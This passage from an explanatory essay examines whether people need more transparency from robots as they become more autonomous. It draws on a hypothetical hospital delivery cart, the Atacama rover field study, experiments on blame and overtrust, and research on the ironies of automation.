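# Why people need to understand a robot's decisions better as it becomes more autonomous

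## What do autonomy, initiative, decision logic and transparency mean for a robot?

Robots differ in how much of their work they carry out and decide on without a person. Three versions of a hospital delivery robot, a wheeled cart that carries medicines and blood samples between wards, illustrate this. A porter steers the first with a joystick and watches through its camera. The second drives itself along a route the porter has entered and stops when something blocks the corridor. The third can read the hospital's stock records, and when a ward runs low on saline, it collects a box from the store and delivers it without anyone having ordered it.

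A common argument in robotics is that the more decisions a robot makes and actions it starts by itself, the more the people responsible for it need to understand how it decides. Proponents conclude that designers must make robots transparent. One early source of the argument is a field study of a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, and proponents have since offered several reasons for it. Testing the argument requires defining its terms first, because roboticists use "autonomy" to mean at least half a dozen different things.

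Autonomy here means how far a robot senses, decides and acts without human input while it runs. The steered cart has almost none, the route-following cart has a fair amount, and the errand-choosing cart has the most. The porter's job changes with the cart's autonomy. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), an interview study, points out that a person has to attend to a remotely steered robot during the entire task, while a delivery robot needs orders only at intervals and works alone in between. The porter in charge of the errand-choosing cart is a supervisor, someone who oversees a robot without steering each action. Oversight is the ability and the authority to monitor the robot, to correct or stop it, and to review afterwards what it did. A porter who can follow the cart on a screen but has no stop button therefore does not have oversight.

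A robot's decision logic is the goals, information and rules, or the learned computation, that it uses to choose an action. The route-following cart needs only a few rules, which tell it to follow the stored route, stop for obstacles and wait. The errand-choosing cart needs stock thresholds, a ranking of wards by urgency, a map and an estimate of how busy the lifts are. Engineers can write this logic as rules that people can read, or they can train a neural network to turn camera images and stock figures directly into movements. A cart controlled by such a network runs on a learned policy, which has no list of rules to read.

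A robot is transparent to the extent that a person can find out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Suppose the cart turns left at a junction although the ward is to the right. If the cart is transparent, a nurse who sees the turn can also find out that the right-hand corridor is closed and that the cart will arrive by the far door. An explanation is a statement by or about the robot that gives reasons for an action, such as "corridor closed, using lift B" on the cart's display. A light that flashes before a turn or a map of the planned path can also make a robot more transparent.

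Such signals give people situation awareness and common ground. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a porter sees that the cart has stopped, understands that a bed is in its way, and expects the saline to be late. Common ground is the knowledge that partners in a joint task share and know they share. If the porter knows about the closed corridor and the cart's map shows it too, but the porter doesn't know the map is up to date, they have the same information without common ground. The porter may then hurry off to redirect the cart unnecessarily.

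### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy began under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms on the sea floor, and set out ten levels between a human who does everything and a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the list in 2000. For a single decision, which way the cart should go, their version runs like this:

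| Level | What happens when the cart needs a route |
|---|---|
| 1 | The porter chooses and drives the route with no help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible routes |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one route, and the porter may choose another |
| 5 | The cart takes the suggested route if the porter approves |
| 6 | The porter has a limited time to veto the route before the cart sets off |
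| 7 | The cart sets off, and the computer then always informs the porter |
| 8 | The cart sets off, and the computer informs the porter only on request |
| 9 | The cart sets off, and the computer determines whether to inform the porter |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and disregards the porter |

From level 7 upwards, the cart always picks its route and drives it unaided. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how much the porter gets to know. On this scale, a robot that reports more is therefore less autonomous by definition. But the question of whether transparency should rise with autonomy makes sense only if the two can vary separately.

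In 2014, Beer, Fisk and Rogers developed a scale of autonomy specifically for robots, which Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) count among the seminal scales in their field in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. Beer and colleagues define an autonomous robot as one that can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses and act to reach a goal, "either given to or created by the robot", without external control. Their levels run from manual work to full autonomy, depending on whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. Two neighbouring levels differ mainly in whether the human watches and intervenes when the robot gets into difficulty or the robot asks for help.

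A single number cannot fully describe a robot's autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a machine can take over, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023), a review of farm robots, uses the same four functions and applies the ten-point scale to deciding and acting.

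If the hospital cart is given good cameras and a program that predicts which corridors will be crowded, but must wait for the porter's approval before every trip, it scores high on acquiring and analysing information, low on selecting a decision, and high on carrying it out. An older kind of cart, which follows a magnetic strip in the floor at fixed hours, takes in almost no information and analyses none, but drives the whole way unaided. Averaging the scores for the four functions would hide the difference between these carts, even though the people around them need to know different things. A porter who approves trips has to judge how good the crowd predictions are, while people near the strip-following cart need only a timetable.

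Engineers have built systems that transfer functions from the user to the robot one at a time. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), users direct robots in a kitchen with an eye tracker and with EEG, a recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. At the lowest level, the user navigates with eye-tracking commands, picks objects by looking at them and triggers each action by EEG. At the middle level, the main change is that the user selects a landmark and the robot drives there. At the top level, the user still decides what to do and when, but conveys only an overall intention, such as getting a particular drink, and the robot does the driving and handling.

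Some reviewers have therefore stopped using a single label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in medical care, recommends that researchers report four things side by side: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. The last item describes the people around the robot, so it could be completely different at two hospitals that bought the same cart.

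### Six forms of autonomy

Researchers who write about autonomous robots often do not say which of these things they mean. Kim and colleagues collected 500 full research articles from four leading venues for human-robot interaction, all with some form of the word "autonomy" in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them the word served only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 defined it, 98 of them explicitly and 137 by implication. (The remaining 27 used it only when summarising related work, or meant human autonomy.) From the definitions, and from what philosophers and psychologists have written about autonomy in people, the authors derived six forms:

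- Operational autonomy, in 178 papers, is the degree to which the human operator stays out of things while the robot runs. The strip-following cart has a great deal of it.
- Shared autonomy, in 49 papers, is the degree to which operator and robot are both purposefully involved. The porter might set the speed while the cart steers round people, or the cart might drive the corridors and leave the lifts to the porter.
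- Cognitive autonomy, in 34 papers, covers reasoning, deciding, learning and moral judgement. A cart that weighs one ward's request against another's has some.
- Non-deterministic autonomy, in 18 papers, is the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour before it starts. The instruction "forward ten metres, turn left" leaves the cart little of it, and "get to ward 6" leaves it more.
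- Physical autonomy, in four papers, concerns freedom of movement and supply of energy. A cart that may leave the building and can recharge itself ranks high.
- Intentional autonomy, in three papers, is the degree to which the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally. A cart that roamed the corridors at random would need no operator and would still have none.

The counts add up to more than 235 because a paper could fall under several forms. They are also approximate. Four researchers agreed on the procedure using 40 papers, then only one annotator classified each remaining paper unless it was ambiguous. The authors assume that the 238 papers with a bare label meant the operational form, if any, and they admit that nobody has a clear way to measure the non-deterministic form.

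The strip-following cart runs all day without an operator, yet anyone can learn everything it will do from a floor plan and a timetable. A cart with non-deterministic autonomy, which works out its own route, may not need an operator any more often, but nobody can tell from a floor plan where it will go. If people need to understand a robot better as it becomes more autonomous, operational autonomy alone can hardly be the reason.

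Kim and colleagues use their distinctions to explain two findings about trust that seem to conflict. A study of exercise robots by Schneider and Kummert (2021) linked more autonomy to more trust, while a field study of a robot in public by Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022) linked it to less. Kim and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true because autonomy in the exercise study appears to mean how much humans intervene, while in the field study it appears to mean the robot's mental capabilities. People may welcome a robot that needs no supervision and still feel uneasy about one that seems to think. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the robots, places and people involved. An experiment that varied both forms of autonomy on one robot would test it more directly.

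### Autonomy and initiative

Initiative means starting an action, or taking or handing over control, without being asked. It often comes with autonomy, so the two are easy to confuse. The route-following cart has autonomy without initiative because it drives itself, but only after the porter sends it. A steered cart has very little autonomy, but it shows initiative when it briefly takes control to brake for a patient on crutches.

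Taking initiative can even lower a robot's autonomy. The definitions that Kim and colleagues collected include one from Naghsh and co-authors' work on robot swarms for firefighting, in which a robot "can choose to reduce its own autonomy level" and pass decisions to someone else. A cart that pages the porter to steer it around a spill takes the initiative, because nobody told it to ask, but it gives up autonomy, because the porter then does the driving.

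*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes a related distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The route-following cart is only self-sufficient. Self-directedness is similar to initiative but not the same. A cart could choose its own errands but do so only when a porter presses a button, so it would never start anything on its own.

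### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust is the willingness to rely on a robot when its failure would have consequences. Sending the cart off with the last unit of matching blood takes far more trust than sending it with empty boxes. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the machine completely. On this account, trust can substitute for understanding as well as result from it.

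Whether trust is a good substitute depends on its calibration, meaning how well it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. A porter who trusts the cart the right amount in a dry corridor at noon may trust it too much on a wet floor at night. Overtrust means relying on a robot beyond its abilities. It leads to what Lee and See call misuse, in which people unwittingly violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. Undertrust means relying on a robot less than its abilities warrant, and it leads to disuse, in which people reject help the robot could have given.

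The standard example of overtrust is an experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each participant to a conference room. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot stood outside the door and pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs that participants had entered through. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly minutes earlier. Robinette said, "We absolutely didn't expect this," in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

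The study involved only 26 people in one building, so it shows that overtrust can be extreme but provides little evidence of how common it is. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) notes that in the same researchers' earlier trials in virtual environments, people did not follow a faulty robot. It suggests that a sense of real danger may make people rely on the robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. However, the comparison cannot isolate danger as the cause, because a robot on a screen differs from one in a smoky corridor in other ways too. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) raises another concern, that evacuees might wait for a robot to arrive before they leave.

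The hospital cart that chooses its own errands can also illustrate undertrust. It once took saline to the wrong ward because its map had two doors mixed up. Engineers corrected the map, and the cart has since made a thousand deliveries without a mistake, but the porter still walks behind it on every trip. The porter's caution made sense when the map was wrong, but now it wastes time. The people who ignored the faulty robot in the virtual trials did not undertrust it, because it really was faulty. If someone had repaired it between the demonstration and the alarm, ignoring it would have been a mistake, but people could not have told that it had been repaired by looking at it.

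## Which observations first linked a robot's autonomy to the need to explain it?

Much of the early evidence comes from two studies. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, tested how a robot's autonomy and whether it explains itself affect how people assign credit and blame. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, reported on scientists who explored the Atacama Desert through a rover thousands of kilometres away. The desert study bears more directly on what people need to know about a robot, and Stubbs's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (2008), describes it in the most detail.

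### Two field seasons in the Atacama

Life in the Atacama was a project, funded mainly by NASA, to test methods for exploring Mars and to learn about life in the Chilean desert. Its rover, Zoë, had four wheels, solar power, several cameras, a spectrometer and a fluorescence imager mounted underneath. The imager sprayed water or dyes on a small patch of ground, illuminated it and photographed the glow, which revealed molecules such as DNA, protein and chlorophyll. The rover could take a quick version using only water, which detected only chlorophyll, or a full set of images using all the dyes, which took more time and energy.

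The biologists and geologists who wanted the data were in Pittsburgh, while the engineers were in Chile with the rover, Zoë. The two groups communicated once a day in each direction. The scientists sent a plan, the engineers interpreted it and commanded Zoë accordingly, and the scientists received the data after the rover had finished.

One researcher observed the scientists, and one or two others observed the engineers. The researchers limited contact with each other so that each would see events as her own group saw them. They spent 379 hours observing in 2004 and 493 in 2005. Afterwards they searched their field notes, the teams' emails and slides, and the rover's plans for errors and miscommunications, and asked whether a lack of common ground had caused each one. They found 57 such problems during two weeks of operations in 2004 and 91 during 23 days in 2005. Both years averaged about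 four a day, so the higher total in 2005 mostly reflects a longer season.

Stubbs rated Zoë's autonomy separately for sensing, planning and acting, by how much outside guidance the rover needed. This gave her three conditions to compare.

In 2004 the rover Zoë had little autonomy. It could detect obstacles and some of its own faults, but it lost track of its position over long distances, and engineers often drove it by hand. The scientists' main difficulty was not being able to see what was happening around it. They once received a fluorescence image with nearly half the frame glowing, which could have meant they had found life or the camera was broken. They spent almost a day on it before concluding that sunlight had got in.

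By 2005 Zoë could drive itself between places the scientists had chosen and steer around obstacles. The engineers had also started to send a daily "robot report", which listed the actions Zoë had carried out, the ones that had failed and any trouble with the instruments. The scientists still struggled to work out what the rover had done. After each fluorescence image they wanted an ordinary photograph of the same patch and its surroundings, but the photograph often showed the wrong piece of ground. On day 4 they realised that Zoë backed up half a metre after every fluorescence image to plough a mark in the soil. To allow for this, they shortened the drive before the photograph from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. By day 11 they had decided that 1.5 metres had been right.

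For parts of the 2005 season, the scientists could also switch on a "science autonomy" system, which made Zoë more autonomous in sensing, planning and acting. The rover then took and analysed chlorophyll images on its own as it travelled, and was supposed to take a full set of images wherever it found signs of life.

The robot often did not follow up. At 10:20 p.m. on the first day, a scientist looking at a chlorophyll image asked, "Why didn't we have a follow-up on that?" An engineer agreed that there should have been one, and more than an hour later offered some reasons: the software rounded up fractions of a distance, it had to balance resources, and its designers had expected much longer drives than the 180 metres the scientists wanted to make their standard.

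The question came up again on days 2, 3, 4 and 15. On day 15 one person suggested that Zoë might be responding to the difference between two readings. The engineer replied that the algorithm used the raw signal values, and the discussion ended without an answer. The engineers in Chile knew that wet rocks and sunlight under the rover sometimes interfered with the follow-ups, but the scientists in Pittsburgh did not. The scientists had to check the signal strength in each image and calculate the time of day, in case the sun had been at the wrong angle.

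### From "what happened?" to "why did it do that?"

With science autonomy switched on, the scientists generally knew what Zoë had and had not done, but they did not understand why. Stubbs sorted the autonomy-related problems by main cause and found that the cause shifted almost entirely from missing information about the rover's surroundings to a lack of transparency. She uses "transparency" more narrowly than many roboticists do, to mean the process by which people and a robot come to share an understanding of the robot's logic. Problems caused by a lack of transparency also generally took more days to resolve.

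Her argument for treating the two causes separately is good. A scientist standing next to Zoë in 2004 would have seen the sunlight falling under the rover and dismissed the glowing image at once. But a scientist beside it in 2005, watching it drive past a patch of chlorophyll, would still not have known why it didn't stop. Better cameras and more frequent updates can make up for distance, but they don't reveal the rule the rover uses to decide when to stop.

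It also makes sense that questions about reasons appeared only in the third condition. When Zoë followed a plan, the scientists knew why it had stopped at a given rock, because they had told it to. Likewise, the porter who steers the hospital cart knows why it turned left. Once the cart chooses its own route, the reason is in its software, and the porter may have no way to find it.

However, the study gives stronger evidence that autonomy changes what people need to know than that it increases how much they need to know. The teams had about four common-ground problems a day in both years, and Stubbs writes that such problems arose whether autonomy was low or high. She recommends that designers provide context and feedback for robots with little autonomy, and insight into decisions for robots with a lot. The scientists lacked transparency in all three conditions, if the term also covers what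 a robot is doing. The best evidence that the need grew is that questions about Zoë's logic took longer to settle.

The science autonomy system was also new, and it did not work properly. People tend to ask for reasons when something surprises them, and the scientists asked about follow-ups that Zoë should have made and didn't. If Zoë had reliably photographed every patch of chlorophyll, they might have asked very little about its algorithm. We therefore can't tell from these observations how much the robot's autonomy prompted the questions and how much its malfunctions did. Still, a malfunction is harder to recognise when the robot makes the decisions. The scientists knew something had gone wrong if Zoë skipped an image they had ordered, but if it skipped a follow-up, it might have either failed or correctly judged that there was nothing worth photographing.

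Even the missing follow-ups had mixed causes. Rounding and the use of raw signal values were part of the rover's decision logic, but wet rocks and sunlight were part of its surroundings, as sunlight was in 2004. Stubbs discusses this episode twice in her thesis, first as an example of a lack of transparency about decisions and then, in the next chapter, as an example of missing knowledge of the robot's state and context. Both descriptions are reasonable, which makes it harder to rely on a count that assigns each problem one main cause. The researchers who classified the problems had also observed the teams, and they knew which condition each problem came from.

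The daily robot report makes the two years harder to compare. It described what Zoë had done, so the scientists may have asked less about that, leaving a larger share of questions about Zoë's reasons. But the report cannot explain the whole shift, because the scientists had it throughout 2005 and still mostly asked what Zoë had done when it was following their plans. The difference between the two conditions in 2005 is therefore better evidence than the difference between 2004 and 2005.

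Some of the trouble also had little to do with understanding a robot. Stubbs's breakdown of the 2005 season lists 213 errors and miscommunications, 120 of them related to common ground. (This is more than the 91 problems above, probably because a problem that returned on another day counts again.) In 63 of the 120, the scientists lacked information. In 45, the robot or the engineers lacked it, for example because the engineers misread a plan or did not know about a protocol. In the other 12, both teams lacked it. The scientists always dealt with both the rover, Zoë, and a group of people who translated for it, so a hospital whose porters deal with their cart directly would have a different mix of problems.

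The Zoë findings come from one rover and one group of users. Stubbs had earlier interviewed 18 museum employees who looked after a much simpler rover, which visitors sent to examine rocks in an imitation Martian landscape. One employee believed that the rover was trying to judge where its wheels were and sometimes getting it wrong, but it had no sensor for that and made no such attempt. Two others could not work out why it ran well in their offices and badly on the exhibition floor. This rover made far fewer decisions than Zoë did with science autonomy, so even a robot with little autonomy can confuse the people responsible for it.

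### A program that stands in for the robot

Stubbs had observed that the scientists in Pittsburgh wrote a whole day's plan without any response from Zoë and discovered their mistakes only when the data came back. To try to fix this, she next built a "robot proxy", a program that has information about what the robot can do, prompts the user to state their goals, and checks the plan before the user sends it. She tested the idea in two experiments with simulated robots.

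In the first, 36 students and staff with a background in computer science had to uncover a message on three buried fragments of a stone tablet. For each fragment, they chose one of five plans for clearing away the dirt, only one of which was correct, and had up to three tries. Half of them worked with a simple version of the proxy. Before committing to a plan, they could ask for a scale drawing that showed the robot, the fragment and the area the robot's instrument would cover.

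The people with the proxy found the correct plan in 91 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent for those without it. The people with the proxy also sent fewer wrong plans, spent a smaller share of their time reviewing the returned images, and answered more questions about the robot's abilities correctly at the end.

The second experiment used the full program and a harder task, but only 16 people, eight in each group. They planned how a rover should approach three rocks and photograph each one with two instruments. Seven of the eight people with the proxy correctly identified the life on the rocks, compared with five of the eight without it, but this difference was not significant. Those with the proxy did need fewer plans, and their fluorescence images covered more of each rock. They were also better at predicting whether the two instruments' images would overlap and how much of the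 rock would be visible.

The second result is weaker than its reported significance levels suggest. The main tests have 42 degrees of freedom, the number that results from treating the 48 trials as if 48 different people had done them. The experiment had 16 people in two groups, so the tests should have 14. The first experiment does not have this problem.

Both experiments support the view that people command a distant robot better when they can find out beforehand how it will carry out their instructions. They provide little evidence about autonomy, because Stubbs did not vary how much the robot decided within either experiment. The simulated robots also made no choices like Zoë's decision to skip a follow-up, and the proxy answered questions such as "Will the camera reach the rock from here?", which had also troubled the scientists when Zoë was following their plans. In addition, people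 could have improved by correcting the flaws the proxy pointed out in their plans, without understanding the robot any better. The more accurate predictions in the second experiment count against that explanation, but the experiment had too few people to rule it out.

In a minor result of the second experiment, people with the proxy gave the system more of the credit for successful plans, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they assigned blame for failed ones. The other early study was mainly about how people divide credit and blame with a robot.

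### Autonomy and blame

Kim and Hinds took their question from observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023) recount in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* that when such a robot behaved inexplicably or made an error, nurses could not see a reason in the robot itself, so they blamed their co-workers for having done something to disturb it.

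Kim and Hinds tested this in an experiment with four conditions. The robot had either more or less autonomy, and it either explained its behaviour or did not. They report three results:

- When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of both the credit and the blame, and gave less to themselves and to the other participants.
- When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less. They did not blame the robot less.
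- The explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

The third result connects autonomy with explanation. Suppose a hospital cart arrives at a ward without the saline it should have brought. If a porter loaded and sent the cart, the nurses know whom to ask, and a message on the cart's display adds little. If the cart chose the errand itself and displays no message, the nurses may suspect the porter, the pharmacy or whoever last used the lift. A message such as "store empty, returning at 14:00" would show that none of them was at fault. An explanation can therefore protect people from unfair blame, and this protection may matter more when a robot acts independently.

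Later researchers have confirmed the first result more often than the other two. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan gave 164 people descriptions of tasks on which a human and a robot had failed together, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. According to the abstract in NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, people blamed a non-autonomous robot hardly more than the circumstances, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. (The university's press release makes the stronger claim that people usually blamed the autonomous robot.) In one description, printed in the online magazine Inverse, a warehouse robot working without human help arrives at the right inspection station with the wrong parts because of a stocking error earlier in the day. One of the researchers told the magazine that the results were similar in every work setting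 they described.

People will even blame a robot more because of what it is called. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, each in two versions, one with an "autonomous robot" and one with a "machine". In one account, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that the robot or machine is moving pierces the worker's shoulder. The two versions were identical apart from the label, and neither mentioned any choice by the machine.

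Participants blamed the robot more than the machine, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (145 people) and 0.35 points in the second (143 people). They also attributed slightly more agency (abilities such as self-control and influence over events) to the robots, and those who attributed more agency tended to assign more blame. Dawtry and Callan infer that the label raises blame by making people think of the machine as an agent. Their first two experiments cannot show which comes first, since people might also attribute agency to something because they already blame it. They therefore varied the robot's abilities in the third experiment. Participants attributed more agency to a sophisticated military robot than to a simpler one, and blamed it more for a civilian's death.

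These results differ on one point from those of Kim and Hinds, who found that people blamed themselves and each other less when the robot was more autonomous. Dawtry and Callan asked about the humans responsible for safe operation in their first and third experiments. Both times, people blamed those humans equally whichever kind of machine was involved, even though they gave the robot extra blame. The difference may come from the humans' roles. A safety manager is responsible for any equipment on the floor, whereas a teammate's responsibility depends on what the teammate and the robot each did. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that researchers still know little about how people divide blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

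Surprise may also affect whom people blame, separately from autonomy. In an experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, 55 people each carried a weighted box along a path with a human partner, and some met an unexpected event on the way. Those who had no surprise tended to blame themselves for a bad result, while those who had one did not single out themselves, their partner or the event. No robot took part, so the result may not apply to robots. But a robot that chooses its own actions will probably surprise people more often than one that follows a timetable, so studies of blame and autonomy should try to separate the effects of surprise from those of autonomy.

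### Why blame is a poor measure of need

These experiments measure how people assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. The claim that people need to understand an autonomous robot is about what they must know to use, supervise or correct it. A person can have that knowledge without assigning responsibility, and vice versa.

People can blame a robot even when it makes no decisions of its own. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted the items participants had found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews, 65 percent said that Robovie was at least partly to blame. Robovie seemed to act by itself, but the researchers were controlling it remotely, so an explanation of its decision logic could not have helped the participants.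 Dawtry and Callan's readers also blamed a machine more after learning only one word about it.

People can need to understand a robot without wanting to blame anyone. The scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to know why Zoë had skipped its follow-ups so that they could write a better plan for the next day. Deciding whether the rover, the engineers or they themselves were at fault would not have helped them do that.

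Blame does create a need for understanding when someone has to assign it fairly. A hospital manager investigating a missing bag of saline needs to know whether the cart misread the stock records or a porter loaded the wrong box. Kim and Hinds found that an explanation can reduce suspicion of co-workers. But people's willingness to blame a robot doesn't show how much the manager needs to know. Someone who blames the robot automatically may even feel less need to investigate.

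### How a result about blame became a general claim

The psychologist Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force's research office, drew a much broader conclusion from this evidence. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposes a list of what a robot should convey to the people who work with it. Citing the Robovie experiment, Lyons observes that people hold robots responsible for mistakes, and argues that their judgements would be more accurate if they knew a robot's abilities, its intentions and the constraints of its situation. He infers from Kim and Hinds's experiment that "transparency will increase in importance as a system's autonomous capabilities increase".

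Lyons's summary of the experiment differs slightly from Kim and Hinds's own account. Lyons writes that transparency had a greater effect when the robot was more autonomous, and that this effect was to increase blame for the robot and reduce it for others. Kim and Hinds report that autonomy increased blame for the robot, and that the explanation reduced blame for other people but not for the robot.

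Even with the summary corrected, the inference depends on several further assumptions. One is that the size of an effect on blame shows how important transparency is, although a change in blame may not affect whether people use the robot well. Another is that a result about explaining unexpected behaviour applies to transparency in general. Lyons complains that researchers have confined the concept to explanations of behaviour, so by his own standard the experiment tested only part of it. The third is that a difference between two settings of one robot reflects a trend that holds for any increase in autonomy. The effect might just as well level off, or reverse for a robot so reliable that it rarely does anything unexpected.

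Lyons first presents the claim cautiously, as something the experiment "suggests". In the next paragraph, he drops this qualification and writes that with increasing autonomy "the need for transparency is amplified". A reader who starts there would not know that the claim rests largely on a single laboratory result about blame.

The Atacama study would have supported Lyons's claim better, since it concerned people who had to understand a robot to do their work. Lyons cites it only for the point that people and robots perform better when they share context. He also notes that few studies had examined how transparency affects the performance of people and robots together. A direct test of his claim would vary a robot's autonomy and what people can find out about its decisions, then measure how well they supervise it. Some later experimenters set out to do this.

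## Why should the need to understand a robot grow with its autonomy?

When Lyons writes that autonomy amplifies the need for transparency, "need" could refer to what people want to know, what would help them, or what somebody owes them. The argument therefore contains three separate claims:

- The more autonomous a robot is, the more often people will ask why it did something.
- People will supervise an autonomous robot better if they get an answer.
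- Regulators ought to make designers provide one.

It is easy to slide down this list, but none of the claims implies the next.

An answer does not always help the person who asked for it. Suppose the hospital cart waits at a lift for ten minutes and a nurse asks why. The display reads "lift B full, waiting for the next one". The nurse is satisfied, but the saline doesn't arrive any sooner. An answer can also take too long to absorb. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, notes that people who have to decide in real time often cannot stop to study a complex explanation (*Ironies of artificial intelligence*, 2023).

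An answer about a robot's decisions may help people who would never have asked for it. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's own ratings of their situation awareness and objective measures of it. A porter who wrongly believes everything is fine has no reason to ask. As a robot becomes more autonomous and reliable, people could ask fewer questions even as the answers become more valuable.

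Even if answers improve supervision, a duty to provide them needs further argument, because transparency has drawbacks and alternatives. Writing about industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods, criteria and a pace that the operator can follow, and these may not be the most efficient (Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation*, 1983). A hospital might also prevent more mistakes by buying a better sensor or keeping the cart to familiar corridors. But a duty could exist for reasons unrelated to supervision. A patient who received the wrong medicine may deserve to know what happened, even if the porter learns nothing from it.

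Most of the reasons for linking transparency to autonomy support the claim about better supervision. They are that, as a robot becomes more autonomous, commands specify less of what it does, the supervisor sees less of the work, the supervisor's attention and skill fade, and more harm can occur before anyone steps in.

### Commands that leave more open

A porter who steers a hospital cart with a joystick knows what it will do next, because the porter directs each movement. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists less detailed ways to control a machine: programming it, choosing from a playbook of prepared plans, and giving it a goal. The cart could meet a goal such as "keep the wards supplied" through many combinations of errands, times and routes. To predict what it will do, the porter has to know something about how it chooses among them.

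A detailed command also gives people a standard for recognising mistakes. The scientists in the Atacama study lacked one when their rover chose its own follow-ups. Lyons describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. People will leave it alone if they know it is checking a victim for signs of life, but will suspect a fault if they know it should be flying back to base.

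This reason does not apply to the strip-following cart, which cannot choose its route. It also does not apply when a robot's choice makes no difference. If every route to ward 6 takes five minutes and none of them gets in anyone's way, the porter does not need to know how a cart picks one.

### Seeing less of the work

People learn a lot about a situation by controlling it. A porter who has steered the cart all morning knows which corridors are crowded and which lift is slow. According to Bainbridge, operators who control an industrial process by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made about it, which give them more information than the raw readings would. Building up this knowledge takes time, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to prepare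 and must act on very little information.

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review of research on robots that share control with people, describes a trade-off. Operators of a robot with little autonomy know how the work is going but may have too much to keep track of. More autonomy gives them less to do but makes the robot harder to observe and predict. The review concludes that transparency about a robot's intentions and reasoning is especially necessary when autonomy is high.

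The trade-off supports only part of that conclusion, because a camera and a log of the cart's trips could show the porter much of what they no longer see without revealing anything about the cart's reasoning.

### Fading attention and skill

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation makes people worse at the job it leaves them. Designers install an automatic system because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to watch for its failures and take over when they happen.

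Watching is difficult because failures are rare. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert them to a failure, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

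Taking over is difficult because people lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people develop it by acting and seeing the results. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

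Endsley generalised these observations into an "automation conundrum", in which adding automation and making it more reliable both make the people in charge less likely to notice critical information and manage to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. Accident reports don't show how often pilots handled similar trouble successfully, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

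Studies of cars test the prediction about attention more systematically. With partial automation, a car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that of manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads rather than in simulators. However, these comparisons did not measure how well drivers handled a failure of the automation.

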